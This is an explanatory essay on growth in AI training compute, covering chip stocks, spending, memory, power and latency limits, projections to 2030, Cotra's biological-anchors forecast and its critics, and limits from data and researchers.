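Growth in the computation used for the largest known training run may have slowed recently. It rose from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an estimated total of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra about three and a half years later, an increase of roughly threefold a year. If the true total for GPT-6 Astra were four times the estimate, growth since GPT-4 would be 4.5-fold a year, close to the long-run trend.

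### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in *H100 equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. Companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation, 20 million H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, 250 times as much as was used to train GPT-6 Astra.

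The stock of computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. Growth in sales of new capacity has slowed from roughly 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will fall towards the same rate, because each year's sales will soon exceed all earlier sales combined. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the stock of chips.

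### Growing by taking a larger share

The leading developers have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five developers were using at the end of that year:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
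|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Together they had about 6 million, probably less than half of the chips then running. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else. A developer can therefore outgrow the world for a while by renting chips that others would have used, but its share can't exceed 100 percent:

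years until the share reaches 100 percent = ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln(developer's growth ÷ world's growth)

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing capacity, and their capacity grows 4-fold a year while the world's grows 3-fold. They would hold 80 percent in just under five years and all of it in 5.6 years. If the world's capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would hold all of it in 3.4 years. In practice their growth would slow earlier, since other buyers would bid up the price. Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30 percent in 2026.

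There is little sign of that limit so far. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing 3-fold a year. The compute used for a single training run can also grow faster than the developer's total compute for a time, by taking a larger share of the developer's chips.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. The analysts TrendForce forecast that capital investment by nine American and Chinese companies will rise 60 percent, from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).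 If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the 2027 spending will buy 2.4 times as much new capacity as the 2026 spending (1.6 × 1.49), which is about the recent rate of growth.

The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, quoting an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near term, citing Anthropic as evidence. In November 2025 the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue but announced a $50 billion building programme. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

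Most of these loans have a guarantor. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and most of that debt carries 5.75 percent interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5 percent. Lenders are willing to finance growth now, but Broadcom profits from the same boom as Anthropic, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both companies at once. The largest cloud companies are also using up the cash they generate. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five of them would together spend more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*).

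Microsoft did lower its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, but the reason was that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

### Packaging and memory

An AI chip needs a logic die for the arithmetic, stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* beside it, and *advanced packaging*, a thin layer of silicon wiring that joins them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging, and three companies make the memory.

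Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, which eased the shortage. Memory then became the bottleneck. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that all three memory suppliers have effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Newer chips worsen the shortage because they carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of component costs.

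Advanced logic has been easier to obtain than packaging or memory because AI companies can buy supply that would otherwise go into other products. In 2025, four chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies can outbid the makers of those products for a while, but if AI's use of wafers grew by 70 percent a year and supply stayed fixed, AI would use the entire supply in about four years. New factories will delay that limit, but a leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build.

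### Power and construction

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the world's 20 million H100 equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts. If the stock grows 2.5-fold and chips become 40 percent more energy efficient each year, the power needed grows 1.8-fold a year and reaches about 400 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The United States uses an average of somewhat under 500 gigawatts of electricity today. The consultancy McKinsey projects that data centres will need 156 gigawatts in 2030. If AI used all of that, its computing capacity could grow only about 2.1-fold a year.

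The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100 equivalents (Epoch AI). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has about 1.5 million. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled only every ten months, because chips have become more efficient.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a very large power plant typically takes two to three. Getting permits can add to these times, and residents who oppose a data centre can delay it or force the developer to start again elsewhere. Chips can't run until the building is finished and connected to power, so local opposition can slow the growth of capacity even when there are enough chips.

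Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such delays will get longer as projects get larger. Investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, and each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. On this argument, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2035 instead of 2030, which implies that its value would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. OpenAI's spending shows no such slowdown yet, since the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. Lead times also vary a lot, and the first Colossus took only 122 days to build.

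### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A longer training run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods, so the best length is 1/*g* years, where *g* is the growth rate of effective speed. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware improves 1.35-fold, *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the best length is 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, training runs will reach the best length around May 2027.

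Faster progress lowers the limit on how long a training run should last. If better algorithms and data cut the compute required 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the best length would be less than five months. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold unless developers bought chips even faster.

### Why more chips can't always finish a run sooner

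Chips that train a model together must exchange results, and some steps must wait for others. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a three-month training run can be before this becomes a problem.

A model processes a *batch* of tokens, updates its parameters, and only then starts the next batch. Within a batch, each layer needs the previous layer's output. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two such stages in the backward pass. However many chips share a multiplication, it takes at least 9 microseconds to start the work and pass on the results:

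shortest time per batch = 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens in each, the model can train on at most 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the run would take:

6 × (4.4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Beyond this *latency wall*, extra chips don't help at all. They start to help less much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, above which H100s would spend a growing part of their time waiting for data. Splitting a matrix multiplication among more chips gives each one a smaller block of numbers. Halving the sides of a block cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold, so each operation requires twice as much data movement.

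Both thresholds rise with the square of the run's length, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month run. If communication took a tenth of the time and every chip had the fast links that H100s have only within groups of eight, the slowdown would not begin until about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Blackwell systems already link 72 chips this way.

Larger batches could help even more, because the model would need fewer of them. But once a batch is large enough to give a good estimate of the gradient, extra tokens are mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows slowly as models improve. Under a rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which they consider rather optimistic, the slowdown would not begin until 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Their calculation also ignores chip failures. The thresholds could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

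### A projection to 2030

The table starts from 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026. The last column is simple arithmetic and ignores every limit on supply.

| Growth per year | Assumption | Largest run in late 2030 | Years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend since 2020 continues | 6 × 10²⁹ | 20 |
| 3.6-fold | Runs stop getting longer | 2 × 10²⁹ | 25 |
| 2.5-fold | Training grows only as fast as sales of new chips | 4 × 10²⁸ | 35 |
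| 1.5-fold | Spending stays flat and only chips improve | 5 × 10²⁷ | 81 |

The 2.5-fold case is well within reach. Meta's Hyperion site alone should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40 percent utilisation, it could complete a run of 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, nearly matching this case's projection for 2030 two years early.

The 5-fold case would be much harder. A nine-month run of 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 66 million H100 equivalents. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, this hardware would draw about 13 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the equipment and buildings would cost around $670 billion. OpenAI has forecast that it will have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, so one developer might have enough power by 2030, but it would also need chips to serve its users. It seems more likely that growth will stay close to 5-fold until about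 2028 and then slow, which would lead to a run of 10²⁹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

### Which limit comes first

After 2030, shortages of money and power would stop 5-fold annual growth before any other limit did. Each year would require 3.4 times as much money and 3.6 times as much power as the year before. By 2033, a single run would need about $25 trillion of equipment, around a fifth of the world's annual output, and 600 gigawatts of power, more than the United States uses. About a year later, runs would reach the latency wall, which is 2 × 10³² FLOP for a nine-month run. Even if sales of new chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2035.

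The 2.5-fold rate can't last for 35 years either. It requires the industry's spending to grow by about 68 percent a year, and at that pace spending would also pass a fifth of world output in the early 2030s. To support either rate for long, the economy would have to grow far faster than it ever has, and Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up that growth.

Communication delay matters less for an evolutionary search, because separate machines can test candidates with little communication. Energy is the lasting obstacle to performing the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimates for evolution's total computation. Even if chips were free and reached the 16-bit efficiency ceiling for ordinary transistors, a trillion dollars of electricity at today's prices would pay for about 10³⁴ FLOP, a ten-millionth of that total.

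## How forecasts built on compute have fared

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, a forecaster who can guess how much of it human-level AI requires can calculate when it will arrive. Hans Moravec tried this in 1988. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he used the retina to estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule without producing human-level AI. Moravec had estimated the speed needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to train one. A machine running at 10¹³ FLOP/s would take about a thousand years to train GPT-3.

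### Cotra's method

Cotra's 2020 report, which includes the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution's total, is mainly about training. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a *transformative model*, a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

Cotra estimated a probability distribution for the amount of compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then projected how much effective compute a developer could afford in each later year. If 60 percent of the distribution lies at or below the amount affordable in some year, the estimated chance that a transformative model is affordable by then is 60 percent.

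According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The resulting probability was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

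For most of the requirement estimates, Cotra used this formula:

training compute = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

*F* is the FLOP the model performs per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words of reading). *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with α at about 0.8. *H* is the *effective horizon length*, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. *H* is about a second for predicting the next word, because the prediction can be checked at once, but it might be years for running a company well.

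Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Suppose it has 3 × 10⁹ parameters, performs 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and needs an hour of play to show how well it learns. With *K* at 1,700, training it takes 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4 took. If the horizon were one second instead of an hour, training would take 1/3,600 as much computation, roughly what GPT-2 took.

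Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty. People learn new skills from far less experience than gradient descent needs, and natural selection probably shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years each. Training a model to learn as efficiently might require feedback over similarly long periods. But a person can reward a step that looks promising without waiting for the outcome, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

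When examples last different lengths of time, the average horizon is very sensitive to their proportions. Suppose a fraction of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on in tenfold steps up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80 percent, and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

### The six comparisons

Cotra turned this uncertainty into six hypotheses, each tied to something in biology, and gave each a weight.

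| Comparison | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A thousand times what a brain does in 32 years | 10²⁷, adjusted to 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
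| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10 percent went to the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

The three neural-network hypotheses start from an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra raised this to 10¹⁶ for the model, expecting engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than nature's. She gave the model about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the usual ratio of parameters to computation in networks of the time.

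A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. For the lifetime comparison, Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, to 10²⁷, partly because GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text without becoming nearly as useful as a person. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP, and if a similar amount were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to values up to 10²⁷, which raised the estimate to 10²⁸.

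The genome comparison rests on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of directly through brains. Cotra doubted it, because by the same logic the video-game learner would have taken only about as much compute as GPT-3, and nobody had managed to build one.

### What the supply forecast got wrong

Enough time has passed since 2020 to check forecasts of compute supply. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. In the figures below, the expected growth in training compute follows from the other two expected figures.

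| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices, made when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, were close. Training compute still grew faster than expected, mainly because the forecast did not account for training runs getting longer. The forecast of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude.

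Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which implies a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra then lowered the estimate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. The adjustment went in the wrong direction, at least for language models. Cotra had warned that this part of the forecast had received the least work.

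A rough calculation shows how much that number matters. The middle of Cotra's combined distribution is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The calculation assumes that effective compute starts at GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and, before counting algorithmic progress, grows 2.8-fold a year until 2025 and 1.9-fold a year after that. These growth rates follow from Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
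|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | about 2046 |
| 1.7-fold (AlexNet, unadjusted) | about 2040 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | about 2034 |

Replacing that number alone moves the date by twelve years. Cotra also capped spending and the total gain from algorithms, and these caps would make all three dates somewhat later.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) extended the method by letting AI systems do part of the research that improves algorithms and chips. This feedback brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

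Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which together moved its forecast to about 2030. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which implied a much lower requirement for full automation. Alexander describes the correction as if the growth rates accounted for all of it, which makes the original model look slightly better than it was.

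### Where today's largest run falls

Cotra stated the requirement in terms of 2020's methods, so a modern training run's compute must be converted to its 2020 equivalent before comparison. Training GPT-6 Astra, six years after Cotra's report, took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Multiplying that figure by the efficiency gained from six years of algorithmic progress gives the 2020 equivalent.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over six years | 2020-equivalent FLOP | Nearest medians |
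|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 730 | 7 × 10²⁹ | 70 times the lifetime median, a fourteenth of the short-horizon one |
| 10-fold | 1,000,000 | 10³³ | 100 times the short-horizon median, a third of the genome one |

At the 3-fold rate, the largest training run has passed only the lifetime comparison. At the 10-fold rate, it has also passed the short-horizon comparison and is within a factor of 30 of the medium-horizon one, which Cotra thought most likely. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach the medium-horizon median in about four years at the 3-fold rate and in under a year at the 10-fold rate.

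The world economy is plainly not growing ten times as fast as it was in 2020, which is roughly what Cotra meant by transformative, but this does not rule out the comparisons whose medians training runs have passed. Each median is the middle of a range that covers many orders of magnitude. The lifetime range has such a long upper tail that a good part of it lies above a run 70 times larger than its median. An economy also takes time to reorganise around a new technology, so a model could be capable enough before its effects show up in growth figures.

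The conversion relies on estimates of algorithmic progress, which come from tasks that models of both periods can attempt, and part of the measured gain appears only in large runs. So nobody knows whether 10³³ FLOP spent with 2020's methods would have produced something like GPT-6 Astra.

The calculation also applies the average gain to every developer. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, possibly because xAI's methods had fallen behind. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total once experiments are included, but neither Cotra's formula nor the conversion counts experiments.

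Alexander tries to choose between the horizons using METR's measurements of task length. He argues that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which rules out the short-horizon comparison. He seems to confuse two quantities. METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience each training example requires. Developers trained today's models mostly on next-token prediction, which has a horizon of about a second, and then used reinforcement learning on longer tasks. If such models can do a day's work, that is some evidence for shorter horizons.

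### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks forecasting human-level AI from computing power is unsound. He argues that its arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition grows, and how much computing power it takes to build a mind at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate available computing power from a graph, but the growth of knowledge is much harder to quantify, and they know almost nothing about the third factor.

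He argues that the brain is a poor guide to what a good design would need. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He also estimates that the brain uses around half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. He expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete, and human-level AI to arrive well before 2050.

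Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. Cotra didn't claim that developers would build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020. In an earlier essay on his blog, Cold Takes, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had defended the method as a way to set rough limits. If brute force would probably be enough by some year, a cleverer method can only make the date earlier.

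That defence works for the upper end of the forecast, but it is weaker for Cotra's 8 percent probability of transformative AI by 2030, which many people read as a reason not to expect it soon.

In Alexander's view, the new paradigm had not appeared by early 2026. Scaling laws had mostly held, and the largest surprise was that task length grew faster after reasoning models arrived in 2024. Yudkowsky was wrong, so far, about what would break the forecast. But he was probably right that 2050 was too late, and Cotra had moved the median to about 2040 by 2022. The forecast's largest error was in how fast knowledge about algorithms would grow, which Yudkowsky had singled out as hard to quantify.

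### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the forecast's elaborate biology hardly mattered. If computing power keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat evolution. On this view, the forecast mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one was still useful because it turned them into a date.

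*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes a related point, that a requirement spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude should not reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. How much the spread matters depends on the growth rate. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes 36 years to grow by 20 orders of magnitude, and at 10.7-fold it takes 19. Alexander notes that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's dates, because the high and low comparisons roughly cancel. (He also gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for the evolutionary comparison, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.)

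Moore's law turned out to be the wrong part of the forecast to criticize, since most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. But nostalgebraist had also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of the evaluation group Apollo Research, identified the more general mistake. Cotra had given the compute requirement a very wide range but had used single numbers for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, which made the forecast overconfident. A range for algorithmic progress that included 3-fold a year would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

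### From biology to task length

Newer forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on what models can already do. METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on software tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, once guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development when it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If METR's trend continues, models would reach tasks of three working weeks in about eight months and three working months in about fifteen.

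In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicts that AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

A forecast based on task length avoids converting between brain and chip computation, and METR can check the trend every few months. But forecasters still have to guess the requirement, in hours instead of FLOP, and the trend comes mostly from software tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling time holds, a tenfold error in the required task length would move the forecast date by about a year.

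## Whether compute is the main bottleneck

The bottleneck on AI progress is the input that would speed progress up most if it alone increased. Besides compute, the main candidates are data and researchers. Economists compare inputs by their *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when one input grows by 1 percent. If 1 percent more compute speeds up progress by 0.6 percent and 1 percent more researchers speeds it up by 0.3 percent, compute is the tighter limit.

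Budgets give a rough idea of these elasticities. A well-run company moves money towards whatever helps most per dollar, until an extra dollar helps equally everywhere. At that point, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, each input's elasticity equals its share of the research budget. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that went to research, compute would make up 59 percent of the research budget. Compute was therefore probably Anthropic's main bottleneck in 2025, at least in the company's own judgement.

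Budget shares are a guide only to small changes. The effect of a thousandfold increase in one input depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which says how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of compute and one unit of researchers, and both matter equally:

progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much faster progress becomes if the laboratory adds researchers but no compute.

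| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | no ceiling |

The fixed supply of compute caps progress when σ is below 1 (the inputs are *complements*) but not when σ is above 1 (they are *substitutes*).

Compute could be a real bottleneck and still leave room for an enormous speed-up. The row for 0.83 matches an example in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Forethought calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. The formula is symmetrical, so it gives the same maximum speed-up for today's researchers with unlimited compute. A curve fitted around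 today's mix of inputs may well be inaccurate after such large changes.

### How much text is left

Pretraining needs text as well as compute, and the supply of text grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of public human-written text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), who made the estimate, expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Typical training sets contain up to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

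The date depends on how fast training runs grow. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense model on *D* tokens takes:

6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*² FLOP

Training on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 27 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size around the end of 2028, or between mid-2027 and mid-2030 given the uncertainty in the token estimate. A developer that trains a smaller model on 100 tokens per parameter would run out of text about a year sooner. Reinforcement learning delays that date because its compute needs no new web text.

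Compute grows with the square of the data, so a run with five times the compute needs only 2.2 times as much text. But the amount of text on the web grows by only about 3 percent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Some of the new text also comes from AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four pages that a web crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited.

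### Using compute to stretch the text

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much this helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

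effective tokens = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R*\* is about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth one pass over 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however many passes are made.

The formula overstates the value of heavy repetition because it implies that extra passes never do harm. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called *overfitting*. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most of the overfitted models out when fitting the formula. In newer experiments, reported in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), about a quarter of the models trained on repeated text did worse than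 models trained on the same text only once.

Chai and Xiong found that a second pass over the same text helps a model nearly as much as fresh text. On average, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes if the model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. When the text is fixed, the best use of extra compute is to increase model size and the number of passes in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the number of passes. With half a billion tokens of text, the predicted loss was lowest at 5.3 passes, which takes roughly 30 times as much compute as a single pass with a correspondingly smaller model. Beyond this point, more compute raised the predicted loss under any split between model size and passes.

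A factor of thirty is about two years of growth at the recent pace. It postpones the dates above by less than two years, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition. The largest model behind these predictions had only 361 million parameters, and all the models used the same training recipe.

A better training method can move the limit. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens but as much compute as they could use. They first increased *weight decay*, a penalty that discourages memorising by keeping parameters small. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one, and with it performance kept improving as models got larger. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models combined this way did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

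Kim and colleagues estimate that, by combining these methods, a developer with unlimited compute could match the standard recipe's best result with 5.17 times less text. If the same gain held for the whole stock of text, it would allow runs about 27 times larger. That is a long extrapolation, because the stock is more than a million times larger than the sample in the main experiments. Running many models for every answer would also take a lot of compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 percent of the improvement. *q0* (2026) describes a way to also save training compute, by taking the group of models from different stages of one run.

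### From text to tasks

Developers can also make new data. They have models write practice problems, solutions and explanations, and they build *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated tasks with an automatic grader. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

Text that a model writes for its own training adds little unless something separates the good from the bad. Proof checkers do this in mathematics and software tests do it in programming, so compute can produce almost unlimited training data in those fields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers got a one-time boost from filtering web text but may be able to keep expanding the supply of training tasks, perhaps with AI's help.

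Running a company and choosing a research programme have no such grader. Their results take years to appear and depend on many other things, so examples and feedback still have to come from people or from the real world. The shortage of data is therefore likely to hold back some abilities much more than others.

### Researchers and experiments

Most of the compute that developers spend on research never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three companies:

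| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

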